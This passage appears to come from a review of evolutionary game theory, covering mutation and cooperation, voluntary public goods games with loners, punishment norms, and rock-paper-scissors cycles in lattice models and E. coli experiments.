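The effect of mutation on cooperative spells depended on population size. In a population of 100, more mutation always made them shorter. Small populations still cooperated more on average as mutation increased, but only because it shortened the spells of defection even more. In a population of 1,000, cooperative spells lasted about 50,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.0003, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can hold a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC.

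Mutation holds large populations near cooperation quite reliably. A small population, however, can keep collapsing and recovering, and mutation makes both the collapses and the recoveries happen sooner.

These results also depend on the strength of selection. A population of 1,000 with β = 100 was cooperative more than 90% of the time at mutation rates from 0.0003 to 0.04. Above about 0.05, mutation overwhelmed selection and average payoffs stayed between the cooperative and defective levels. But extremely strong selection reduced cooperation, because players almost never copied a less successful role model and the population had difficulty leaving defection. With β = 10,000, a population of 100 was cooperative at most about 15% of the time.

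Larger populations did better in Nowak's simulations, unlike in the earlier simulations with complexity costs. Nowak's strategies all have the same complexity cost, so ALLD has no protection from neutral mutants.

### When mutation produces a cycle

Mutation can also create lasting cycles, as in Toupo and colleagues' model with ALLD, ALLC and a costly TFT. These are limit cycles, closed loops that attract nearby paths, so a population on one returns to the same regular swings after a small disturbance. Without mutation, the replicator equation with three strategies cannot produce limit cycles, whatever the payoffs.

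In one example, playing TFT lowers a player's payoff by 0.04 per round, and ALLD players mutate into ALLC players at a rate of 0.08. Defectors are almost absent for most of the cycle but return in brief spikes. Average cooperation is therefore high, but its collapses recur indefinitely.

The cost of TFT helps explain why this model can cycle while the model with GTFT settles near cooperation. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, let x be the share of defectors and k the cost of TFT. TFT earns 3 − k − 2x and ALLC earns 3 − 3x, so TFT does better than ALLC only if x is greater than k, which here means that defectors make up more than 4% of the population. When defectors are rarer, selection favours ALLC over TFT, which makes it easier for defectors to return. GTFT has no such cost in the model of Tkadlec and colleagues, so even a tiny share of defectors gives it an advantage over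 ALLC.

A cost does not always lead to cycles, though. With other costs and mutation rates in Toupo and colleagues' model, the loop could shrink to a single point, and the population would spiral towards a steady mix with substantial cooperation. When every strategy mutated into both others at the same rate, the stable state of defection that can exist alongside the cycle also disappeared for some settings, so even a population that started near universal defection would recover.

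### When mutants resemble their parents

Most of these models let a mutant adopt any strategy directly. This makes recovery easier, because a defector can become a reciprocator in one step. Real agents may be more likely to try something close to what they already do.

In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tested the effect of this assumption with eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote each strategy as three digits, which give the first move, the response to cooperation and the response to defection, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. ALLC is 000, TFT is 001 and ALLD is 111. In one version of the model, a mutant could be any of the other seven strategies with equal probability. In the other, it differed from its parent in only one digit.

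With unrestricted mutation, TFT was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtook it only when selection was very strong. With one-digit mutation, ALLD overtook TFT under much weaker selection, and the population spent less time in fully cooperative states.

The strategies' codes may explain this. ALLD and TFT differ in two digits, so a single mutation can no longer turn ALLD into TFT. It can produce suspicious tit-for-tat (101), which ties with ALLD, but that strategy has to survive until a second mutation turns it into TFT. ALLC, however, is still only one digit away from 010, a strategy that exploits it. 010 cooperates once and then does the opposite of its partner's last move, so it defects against ALLC from the second round onwards.

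García and Traulsen mostly studied rare mutations, so their result does not show that the hump would disappear if mutants resembled their parents. But it weakens the case that frequent mutation would help as much in practice, because much of the benefit comes from supplying reciprocators to a population of defectors. A high mutation rate may not do that if most mutants are slightly different defectors.

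*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a case where this supply was missing. Reciprocity never evolved spontaneously in the simulated robots. Their own mutations failed to produce it, and most individuals became plain defectors. The experimenters then added an average of one reciprocator per generation. This small, steady supply was enough for reciprocity to persist in all 15 simulations, and the robots helped each other fairly often.

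Nowak's results also depend on which mutants appear. In most of the simulations, each probability in a mutant's strategy had a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1. This makes mutants with clear-cut responses, such as TFT, more likely. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly from the whole range, populations reached the maximum payoff in far fewer games.

### Which strategies are allowed

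Like the model with TFT, the model with ALLD, GTFT and ALLC is open to the objection that its choice of strategies favours cooperation from the start. Tkadlec and colleagues tested this by making half of all mutants ALLD and a quarter each GTFT and ALLC, and the valley and the hump both remained. Similar findings for much larger strategy sets also count against the objection.

In other models of cooperation, changing the set of available strategies can reverse the result. García and Traulsen (2025) compare versions of a game in which players can contribute to a shared pool, defect by taking from it without contributing, or stay out for a fixed income. Some players can also pay to punish others. With four strategies, only contributors can punish and only defectors can be punished. Punishment then becomes common and supports high levels of cooperation. With 24 strategies, anyone can punish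 anyone, and cooperation collapses. It returns with a set of nine strategies, in which those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished.

A larger set of strategies is therefore not necessarily more realistic. If the game represents a group hunt, someone who stayed at home may not be able to see who contributed, which would justify the nine strategies. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of equal complexity unless the situation rules it out, and checking the assumptions against observed behaviour.

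They also discuss models in which players use others' reputations to decide whether to help them. If everyone judges reputations by the same fixed, highly cooperative norm, players have four rules for responding to a reputation, and they cooperate. If each player can also adopt any of 16 norms, there are 64 combinations and cooperation collapses. Players who behave alike but judge others differently earn the same payoff, so their norms can drift, much as GTFT players can drift towards ALLC.

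Adding strategies can also help cooperation. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, studied a one-shot donation game in which players can first send a free, non-binding signal that they intend to cooperate. They extended an earlier four-strategy model to include all eight deterministic combinations of whether to signal and how to respond to the partner's signal or silence. Strategies that require reasoning about the partner's signal have their payoff slightly reduced.

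When players interacted only with their neighbours on a grid and the penalty for reasoning was small, the full set of strategies sustained high cooperation until cooperators gave up about 23% of the benefit they provided, compared with 13% for the smaller set. One of the omitted strategies, which Song and colleagues call suspicious cooperation, accounted for much of the difference when the dilemma was weak. Suspicious cooperators stay silent, cooperate with silent players and defect against those who signal. They exploit unconditional cooperators but lose to unconditional defectors. Those defectors lose to players who signal and cooperate only with others who signal. Unconditional cooperators then replace these conditional cooperators because they avoid the penalty for reasoning, which completes the cycle. When any player could meet any other, defectors dominated with either set.

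The benefit of frequent mutation also depends on which strategies players can use. Nowak compared two sets of nearly deterministic strategies in populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 0.01. Populations using the 16 strategies with a memory of one round failed to reach the maximum payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Those using the 65,536 strategies with a memory of two rounds reached the maximum payoff in every game tested.

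## Voluntary public goods games, in theory and with 280 students

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can support cooperation by remembering what their partner did. This works badly in large groups, because a player who stops contributing to punish one defector also hurts everyone who contributed. Fining individual defectors avoids that problem, but only if players can tell who defected. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied what happens when players may decline to take part, a mechanism that requires neither memory nor identification.

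### The rules

In an ordinary public goods game, each of N players chooses whether to put a dollar into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all N, including those who put in nothing. With six players and r = 3, each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who contributed it. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the dollar, even though all six would triple their money if they all contributed. The same conflict arises whenever r is greater than 1 and less than N.

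The voluntary version adds loners, who turn down the invitation and earn a small fixed income σ. From time to time, N randomly chosen members of a large population get the chance to play. If S of them accept and n of those contribute, the payoffs are:

- r·n/S for a defector, who joins but does not contribute;
- r·n/S − 1 for a cooperator, who joins and contributes; and
- σ for a loner.

The loner's income, σ, lies between 0 and r − 1, so a loner earns more than a member of a group of defectors but less than a member of a group of cooperators. A player who agrees to join but finds no other participants also earns σ. Players choose a strategy before they know who else is in the sample, so they can't choose whom they play with or respond to them.

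### Why each strategy gives way to the next

Defecting is profitable when most people cooperate, because a defector always earns one unit more than a cooperator in the same group. Once most people defect, the pool is nearly empty and loners do better. The return of cooperators after that is harder to explain, because defectors out-earn them in every group.

Whether a player gains by defecting depends on group size. In a group of S players, a contributor gets back r/S of each unit, so switching from cooperating to defecting gains 1 − r/S. With r = 3, a player who switches gains 0.4 in a group of five, gains nothing in a group of three, and loses 0.5 in a pair. When most people are loners, the few who want to play end up in small groups, where contributing earns them more than defecting.

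When a defector and a cooperator form a pair, the defector still earns more (1.5 against 0.5). But two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so if partners are equally likely to be of either type, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75.

This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group is reversed when the groups are pooled. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten players and r = 5:

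| | Cooperators | Defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over both groups | | | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Cooperators do better overall because most of them are in the group with the full pool. Random groups of ten would seldom be this lopsided. With random mixing, cooperators do better on average only when groups are typically smaller than r.

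### Bursts, loops and steady mixtures

Suppose players occasionally compare payoffs with a random member of the population and, if the other person earns more, copy that person with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population this gives the replicator equation, which Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) analysed completely in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*.

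If r is 2 or less, even a pair of players faces the dilemma, and defectors always do better than cooperators on average. Cooperation appears only in short bursts, after which everyone drops out again.

If r is greater than 2, cooperators earn more than defectors once loners pass a certain share of the population. The population then circles endlessly around a mixed equilibrium. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the threshold is about 46% loners, and the equilibrium is 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors.

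The population follows a closed loop set by its starting point. If a shock pushes it onto a wider loop, it stays there, neither recovering nor getting worse. Wider loops are bad for cooperation, though. In numerical calculations, Hauert and colleagues found that a population on a wide loop spends most of its time close to universal non-participation, where change is slowest.

The loops also depend on how people learn. They persisted in simulations of 5,000 players who always copied a randomly chosen player if that player earned more. Occasional mistakes, random changes of strategy, and random variation in σ, r and N made little difference. But when players switched to whichever strategy was best given the current mix, the swings died down and the population settled on a stable mixture of all three strategies. Hauert (2005) adds in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that under some rules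 the swings grow until only one strategy survives.

Loners also protect cooperators when players interact only with their neighbours on a lattice. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), for example, learning agents began to cooperate at an r of about 2.02 with loners and 3.29 without them.

### A public good that benefits nobody

Cooperation never dies out when r is greater than 2, but the population gains nothing from it. Over a full cycle, cooperators, defectors and loners all average exactly σ.

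Over a full loop, every share returns to where it started, so each strategy's growth rate, which is its payoff minus the population's average, averages zero. Averaged over the loop, each strategy therefore earns the same as the population. Loners always earn σ, so the other strategies average σ too. In the example above, players average 1, although they would earn 2 each if they all cooperated.

The "Red Queen" in the 2002 paper's title refers to this result. Players keep adjusting their strategies but are no better off in the long run.

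Making the public good more productive raises neither the share of cooperators among participants nor the average payoff. Members of a group earn on average r − 1 times the share of cooperators among them. If that exceeds the loner's income σ, more people join, and free riding increases in the larger groups until the advantage is gone. Averaged over a cycle, the share of cooperators among participants is therefore σ/(r − 1), which falls as r rises. If r goes from 3 to 4 in the example, the equilibrium share of loners drops from 46% to about 20% and defectors double to about 53%, while cooperators stay at about 27%. The average payoff is still 1. Raising the loner's income does increase the share of cooperators among participants and the average payoff.

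A population resting at the mixed equilibrium also earns σ, so the cycling does not explain this waste. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, divided the population into two groups that play together but copy only their own members. From many starting points, the cycles shrink and each group settles into a steady mixture. If one group starts dominated by a single strategy, the population instead swings towards the extremes. Whenever the population settles, it has the same overall shares of cooperators and loners. Convergence makes cooperation steadier in this model, but not more common or more profitable.

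In the compulsory game everyone ends up defecting and earns 0, so the freedom to leave raises the payoff per person by σ. But people would also earn σ if everyone lived alone, so the public good itself adds nothing to their payoff.

### Twenty groups of students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski tested the predicted cycle on 280 first-semester biology students in Bonn, Hamburg and Kiel (Semmann 2003, *Human Cooperative Behavior*). The students played in 20 groups of 14 for 57 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. They sat between partitions and made their choices with silent switches.

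In each round, a computer picked six of the 14 students. Each of the six could take 1.25 euros as a loner or join the public goods game. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute 1.25 euros, before learning how many others had joined. The program multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the total among everyone who had joined. All 14 then saw the results on a large screen.

For the first seven rounds, those results were fake. Six groups saw a population of mostly loners, eight saw mostly cooperators and six saw mostly defectors, which let the experimenters test each step of the cycle separately. In round eight, students who had seen mostly loners tended to cooperate, those who had seen mostly cooperators tended to defect, and those who had seen mostly defectors tended to stay out, all as predicted.

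The screen showed real results for the remaining 50 rounds. Whenever the most common strategy in a group changed from one round to the next, two strategies could replace it. The predicted one did so significantly more often than the other.

Averaged over all 20 groups, the shares were almost constant late in the game:

| Rounds after the staged start | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
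| 21–35 | 32.2% | 30.1% | 37.7% |
| 36–50 | 32.4% | 29.1% | 38.6% |

The cycles don't show in these averages because the groups were out of step with each other. The experimenters therefore lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy first peaked and averaged the nine rounds that followed. This method almost guarantees a fall right after the peak. The order in which the other two strategies then rose is more informative, and it matched the prediction.

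Fewer students stayed out than the theory predicts (33%, against at least 42%). Among those who joined, 43% cooperated, slightly more than the 38% predicted by the formula σ/(r − 1).

Defectors earned an average of 1.46 euros and cooperators 1.32 euros, compared with the loner's 1.25. Only the defectors' advantage over the loner's income was statistically significant. Semmann suggests that defectors profited because they were less common than expected. Weighting these payoffs by the late-round shares gives an average of about 1.35 euros. Full cooperation would have paid 3.25 euros, so the students gained roughly 5% of what they could have added to a loner's income. The zero-gain result was therefore nearly right for the students, although they did not match the predicted shares exactly.

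The evidence that volunteering sustained cooperation is weaker than the evidence for the cycle. No group played a compulsory version of the game, so Semmann compares the results with earlier experiments, in which contributions usually fell towards zero as the game was repeated.

People may also respond to voluntary participation for reasons that the model leaves out. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) reports a one-shot experiment that separated two possible benefits of voluntary participation. Cooperative people might select each other as partners, or they might deter free riders by threatening to leave. Only the threat of leaving increased contributions. Players in the 2002 model cannot make this threat because they choose their strategies before they meet.

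### From a cycle to a norm of punishment

A cycle that keeps returning to cooperation might allow a more durable arrangement to take hold. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, added a fourth strategy to the game, the punisher, who contributes and then pays to fine each defector in the group. They used a population of 100, groups of up to five, r = 3 and σ = 1. Each fine costs the defector 1 and the punisher 0.3. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, and occasionally one tries a random strategy.

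When such experiments are very rare, the population is nearly always uniform. The table gives the share of time it spends in each state:

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory game | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Voluntary game without punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Voluntary game with punishers | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

Punishers fail in the compulsory game because they cannot spread when they are rare. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors pays for four fines and earns −1.6, while each defector earns −0.4. In the voluntary game, a lone punisher among loners has nobody to fine and earns the loner's income, σ. When two punishers meet, they earn 2 each, twice as much as a loner. If a defector then joins a group with four punishers, the defector earns −1.6 and each punisher earns 1.1.

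Plain cooperators can take over from loners just as easily, but defectors soon displace them and the cycle restarts. When punishers take over instead, the cycle stops for a long time. The cycling gives the population repeated chances to reach a cooperative norm that it could not reach from universal defection. Loners are essential to this, even though they are rare in the long run.

The norm is durable but not permanent. When everyone contributes, punishers have nobody to fine, so plain cooperators earn just as much and can allow defectors to invade, as ALLC players do in a TFT population. In the simulations, punishment occasionally broke down and returned after another series of oscillations.

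More frequent experimentation can help here too. In the compulsory game, punishers prevail only at high mutation rates, because mutation keeps producing defectors, whose presence gives punishers an advantage over plain cooperators. Tkadlec and colleagues found the same effect for generous tit-for-tat.

Hauert and colleagues tested harsher punishment. Letting punishers fine cooperators who fail to punish made almost no difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely all present at once. Fining loners reduced punishers' share of the time from 72% to 40%. It protected punishment once established, but made it harder for punishers to replace loners.

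An institution can punish instead of individuals. According to *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, when participation is optional, even modest penalties can break the cycle and establish cooperation permanently. Optional participation did little for systems that reward contributors.

All of these models require a real alternative to taking part. Hauert and colleagues cite climate preservation as a case where nobody can opt out, and they expect widespread defection there.

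### When anyone can punish

In experiments in many countries, some people who contribute little pay to punish those who contribute more. The 2007 model leaves out this kind of punishment, so Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, let every player punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners. Three ways of playing and eight patterns of punishment give 24 strategies.

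They calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs. Cooperation averaged 34% without punishment and 87% when only cooperators could punish defectors. With all 24 strategies, it averaged 34% again and was below 50% in more than 98% of the combinations.

Punishment stops being an advantage for cooperators because every strategy can use it against its natural invader. Cooperators can fine defectors, but defectors can also fine loners, and loners can fine cooperators. These three strategies were the most common, at 20% to 22% each. The population cycled much as it had without punishment, except that players now also bore the cost of fines. Everyone would gain if all gave up punishing, but a player who then started fining potential invaders would do better than the rest.

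Cooperation could still be high when the public good was very productive and fines were almost negligible. In the combinations with more than 65% cooperation, the average fine was 0.11 of a contribution, compared with 7.45 overall. Strong fines protected all three ways of playing about equally well.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that loners, who stay out of the joint project, seek out contributors to punish. García and Traulsen showed that high cooperation returns if loners can neither punish nor be punished. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people who stay out of a project punish those who take part.

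Rand and Nowak looked for such people in two online experiments. Participants played a voluntary game in groups of four and then a compulsory game with new partners. In one experiment, those who had opted out of the voluntary game contributed less when they had to play. In the other, which allowed punishment in the compulsory game, those who had opted out spent significantly more to punish full contributors. Rand and Nowak regard these results as preliminary and acknowledge other possible explanations.

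Later experiments with a more diverse group of people contradicted them. In *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) found that free riders did most of the punishing of contributors. Loners did not punish cooperators to any significant extent and avoided any involvement when they could. This supports the assumption that loners stay out of punishment, but defectors who punish remain a problem.

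Pancotto and colleagues also found that punishment promoted cooperation more when the game was compulsory. This is a reason to doubt that making participation voluntary would strengthen a norm of punishment that people already follow. It does not refute the 2007 account of how punishment first spreads, because many people in such experiments are already willing to punish.

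## Cyclic dominance in space, from bacteria to lattice models

In the replicator equation, where the population is infinite and well mixed, the cooperators, defectors and loners of the voluntary public goods game can keep replacing one another forever. In a finite well-mixed population, chance eventually removes two of the three strategies, possibly including cooperation. All three can last far longer if individuals interact only with their neighbours.

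### How chance ends a cycle

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied a simple model in which random pairs of individuals meet and the winner turns the loser into a copy of itself. Type A converts B, B converts C, and C converts A. If the three conversion rates are equal and the population is infinite, the product of the three types' population shares never changes, so the shares stay on the closed loop where they started.

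The product of the three shares is 1/27 when they are equal, smaller on wider loops, and zero when a type dies out. Nothing pulls the population towards the centre or pushes it outwards. In a finite population, each encounter moves it at random onto a slightly wider or narrower loop, and this random walk eventually reaches the edge, where one type has no members left to reproduce. One of the remaining two then eliminates the other.

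On average, the first extinction comes after about 0.62N time units, where N is the population size and each individual reacts about once per unit. For a population of 100, that is 62 units. A small swing takes about 11 units and wider ones take longer, so on average such a population completes at most about six swings before losing a type. The model implies that about half of populations lose a type by time N/2, and about five in six by time N.

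Extinction comes this soon because the loops are neutral. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) explains that if a population is drawn back towards a steady mixture, only a rare, large fluctuation can eliminate a type, and the expected wait grows exponentially with N. A population that settles on a mixture is therefore much safer from extinction than one that circles around it. The well-mixed voluntary game also has neutral loops under the replicator equation, so a finite population playing it without mutation should eventually be left with one strategy.

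### Why the weakest type tends to survive

Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008) found in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* that when the three types convert their victims at different rates, the slowest type is almost certain to be the survivor in large populations.

Suppose A converts B at a rate of 0.2, while B converts C and C converts A at a rate of 0.4 each. At the balance point, A and B each make up 40% of the population and C makes up 20%. Because A converts B slowly, B stays common and keeps C rare, and C is the only type that can convert A. C is the most likely to die out first, after which A replaces B.

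This rule mostly holds in populations above about 100. In populations below about 20, the type most likely to survive is the one that takes part in the fewest encounters. The rule also requires exactly three types, according to *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017). It favours cooperators only if they are the slowest to displace their victims.

### The mutation threshold

Mutation can bring back a type that has died out, but above a threshold rate it stops the cycle. Szolnoki and colleagues give this threshold as μ_H = pq/(6(p + 3q)), where p is the rate at which winners remove losers and q is the rate at which survivors fill the empty space.

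The threshold is the point where mutation offsets competition. If we linearise the model's equations around equal shares, competition makes small departures grow at rate pq/(2(p + 3q)). If each individual mutates into each of the other two types at rate μ, mutation makes the departures shrink at rate 3μ.

When p and q are both 1, competition makes small departures from equal shares grow at a rate of 1/8, and mutation cancels this growth when μ is about 0.042. One turn of the cycle takes about 29 time units. At μ = 0.02, a small departure initially grows more than sixfold per turn, and the population ends up in a steady cycle. At μ = 0.06, a departure shrinks to about a fifth of its size each turn, and the population settles at equal shares.

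### Three strains of bacteria

Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* form a cycle of this kind. One strain produces a toxin called colicin, which slows the strain's growth because the toxin takes resources to make. A resistant strain survives the toxin but grows more slowly than a sensitive strain, because the mutations that protect it also make it worse at taking up nutrients. The producers kill the sensitive cells, the sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones, and the resistant cells outgrow the producers.

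*Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* matches the strains to the roles in the voluntary game. Producers are the cooperators, since they give up some fitness to make a toxin that also clears space for others. Resistant cells are the free riders, and sensitive cells are the loners.

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations, in three environments. The first was a shaken flask, from which they moved a sample to fresh liquid every day. The second was a plate, which they pressed onto velvet each day to copy the colony's pattern onto a new plate. The third was also a plate, but they pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

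All three strains survived on the undisturbed plates, where photographs showed patches of resistant cells advancing on producers and producers advancing on sensitive cells. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The scrambled plates show that mixing caused the loss, rather than some other difference between liquid and a solid surface. The resistant strain that remained after mixing corresponds to the free riders in the voluntary game.

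A week is too short to show that the cycle would last. The experimenters stopped because the sensitive strain had begun to produce new resistant mutants, which their model did not allow for. In their computer simulations, the three strains could coexist for at least 10,000 population turnovers when interactions were local.

Berr and colleagues note that the resistant strain was the weakest by their definition, so their rule correctly predicts the survivor in the flasks. But the slow random walk cannot explain how fast the cycle collapsed, because a flask holds billions of cells and losing a type that way would take billions of generations. The cycle failed on its first turn because the contest was so uneven. In the experimenters' simulation of a mixed population, the producers' toxin reached the sensitive cells everywhere and quickly wiped them out, and the resistant cells then displaced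 the producers.

Separate habitats can keep strains coexisting, as a plate can. Szolnoki and colleagues describe an experiment with bacteria in the intestines of mice that shared a cage. Each intestine was fairly well mixed, but migration between mice was enough to preserve the strains. Spatial separation is not always necessary, though. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* cites evolution experiments in which another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, showed rock-paper-scissors dynamics in well-mixed communities.

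### How much movement a cycle can survive

In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) used simulations to explore the range of mobility between a still plate and a shaken flask. They placed three types on a square lattice and let individuals attack a neighbour, reproduce into an empty neighbouring site or swap places with a neighbour. They measured mobility as the fraction of the lattice that an individual typically explores in one time unit.

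At low mobility, the types formed rotating spiral waves and all three survived. When attack and reproduction rates were both 1, coexistence failed above a mobility of about 0.00045. As the lattice grew, the probability of extinction within a time proportional to the number of sites approached zero below this threshold and one above it.

Spirals widen in proportion to the square root of individuals' mobility. At the threshold, they outgrow the lattice, which no longer has room for separate regions at different stages of the cycle. A single type then takes over, and chance determines which one.

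Mobility is measured relative to the size of the lattice, so the threshold allows more movement on a larger lattice. It corresponds to a swapping rate of about 9, or about nine times the rate of attack, on a lattice of 200 by 200 sites, but only 0.09 on one of 20 by 20 sites.

For a Petri dish 10 centimetres wide and ten bacterial generations per day, the threshold is about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, the gel on which bacteria grow, and much less in firmer agar. An experimenter could therefore test the prediction by changing the firmness of the gel.

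### The voluntary game on a lattice

Hauert and colleagues also ran their 2002 public goods game on a lattice, where players interacted with their neighbours and copied more successful ones. The three strategies formed travelling waves in which cooperators replaced loners, defectors replaced cooperators, and loners replaced defectors.

On the lattice, cooperators survived whenever r, the multiplier on contributions, exceeded σ + 1, where σ is the loner's income. Above this threshold, a group of cooperators earns more than loners do. With σ = 0.5, cooperation should therefore persist at r = 1.8, where a well-mixed population shows only brief bursts of it. Without loners, cooperators needed an r of about 3.9, compared with 2 in the voluntary version with σ = 1.

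But at low values of r, the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have been better off without the public good. In the well-mixed game, the average payoff is exactly σ.

Group payoffs suggest why. At r = 2.2 and σ = 1, each member of a group of nine cooperators earns 1.2, only slightly more than a loner. If two of the nine defect, the average drops to 0.93, below a loner's payoff. In a well-mixed population, players would respond by copying loners from anywhere, but on a lattice a player in such a group may have no loner nearby to copy. Locality can thus increase cooperation while lowering its average payoff.

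In Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, players interact with four neighbours instead of eight. With σ = 1, all three strategies coexisted between r = 2 and r = 4.60, and the share of cooperators changed little compared with the other two shares. Without loners, cooperators survived only when r was above 4.53, slightly below the 4.60 at which loners disappeared.

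Even on a lattice, a cycle can end by chance. When r was just above 2, defectors formed a few small islands, and if the lattice was too small they could die out, leaving only cooperators. Hauert describes the opposite outcome at r = 2.2 when every player copies the best-performing neighbour. On a small lattice, cooperators then tend to die out within a few generations. Losing the cycle can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on which strategy becomes rare and dies out.

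The third strategy can also be a hedger, who pays a fee to learn what the other player will do and then does the same. In *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2020) found that when the fee was small, hedgers displaced loners and formed a cycle with cooperators and defectors.

Guo and colleagues also compared a large block of cooperators surrounded by defectors with two smaller blocks, each protected by a thin layer of hedgers or loners. The temptation to defect was as strong as their model allowed. The large block quickly eroded. The smaller ones turned into shifting mixtures of cooperators, defectors and the protecting strategy, and the cycle among these three strategies preserved cooperation as the mixtures spread across the lattice.

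### Local cycles and the evolution of restraint

The survival of the weakest, in which the least competitive species tends to have the largest population, suggests that slow growth could be an advantage. However, *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* (Frean and Abraham, 2001) points out that selection within each species still favours its most competitive individuals.

Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, tested whether local interaction can resolve this conflict. They again used producing, sensitive and resistant strains of *E. coli*, and tracked how the resistant strain evolved. Resistance slows its growth, so further mutations could speed it up considerably.

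They grew the full community in 192 small wells. Every 12 hours, they diluted each well into fresh medium, and each well had a one-third chance of receiving some cells from another. In one treatment the migrants came only from adjacent wells, and in another they could come from any well. In a third treatment, the resistant strain evolved alone with migration between adjacent wells. Each treatment had five replicates.

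After 36 transfers, Nahum and colleagues grew resistant cells from each treatment in competition with their common ancestor. Cells from the full community with local migration were significantly less competitive than those from either of the other treatments. Neither local migration nor the presence of the other strains was enough by itself to produce this effect.

In a patch of resistant cells, a fast-growing mutant replaces its slower neighbours, and the patch then overruns the nearby producers. Those producers had been killing the sensitive cells, which can outgrow resistant ones. With the producers gone, sensitive cells arrive and destroy the patch. Slower-growing patches are less likely to eliminate the producers that protect them. Because migration is local, the fast growers are mostly the ones harmed when they eliminate the producers.

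Cooperation here means altruism. A restrained cell loses ground to faster-growing cells of its own strain, but the patch as a whole survives longer. The cells do not follow a cooperative norm, since they neither adjust their behaviour to what others have done nor punish those that grow too fast. *Clonal selection prevents tragedy of the commons* (2012), which models restraint in a similar cycle, stresses that such individuals cannot enforce common restrictions.

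A simpler explanation for the result is that beneficial mutations spread slowly through a population divided into patches. To test this, Nahum and colleagues simulated a resistant strain that evolved alone but had to occupy the same patches as a resistant strain in the full community. This reduced the growth rate that evolved, but not as much as the full community did. In another simulation, they kept the full community but repeatedly shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells. Restraint then failed to persist, as their explanation predicts.

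In the laboratory, all three strains survived even when migrants could come from any well. The simulations suggest this would not have lasted, since communities with unrestricted migration tended to lose strains over 100 or more transfers.

Unrestrained growth can also backfire without a cycle. Nahum and colleagues cite experiments in which parasites that could spread only locally evolved to be less virulent or less infectious, because aggressive parasites exhausted the hosts around them. Restraint therefore requires overexploitation to have local consequences, which a rock-paper-scissors cycle or other ecological relationships can provide.

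### Keeping regions out of step

When interactions are local, different regions can be at different stages of the cycle. If defectors eliminate the cooperators in one region and loners then replace the defectors, cooperators from elsewhere can spread back in.

Suppose a population consists of ten regions, each without cooperators 20% of the time. If the regions are synchronised, the whole population has no cooperators 20% of the time, and no region can reintroduce them. If the regions are independent, all ten are without cooperators about one ten-millionth of the time. Real neighbours influence each other, so the actual risk lies between these extremes.

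Average cooperation is the same in both cases, and an individual who stays in one region experiences the same local collapses. But the collapse across the whole population is shallower, and recovery is more likely.

Long-range links can remove this protection by synchronizing distant regions. On a large lattice with only local links, the overall shares of the three types stay nearly constant because the local cycles cancel out. Szolnoki and colleagues report that with permanent shortcuts between distant players, the overall shares oscillate even in very large populations. With enough shortcuts, the oscillations become so large that only one type survives.

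The effect depends on how long the links last. When temporary long-range links randomly replace links between neighbours, the overall shares can settle instead of oscillating. In another model, a player who loses an encounter can adopt the winner's strategy or cut the link and connect to someone else. As cutting links becomes more common, the population goes from steady shares to oscillations, then to the loss of all but one type, and finally back to steady shares.

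## Games whose payoffs change along with the strategies

In the models so far, strategies changed while the payoffs stayed fixed, but often the payoffs change too. Fishers who take too much leave less to catch, and a microbe can evolve a better way to absorb a nutrient that its neighbours help to release. A cooperative norm then has to survive changes in the payoffs from cooperation as well as turnover among the players.

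### When cooperation becomes more valuable

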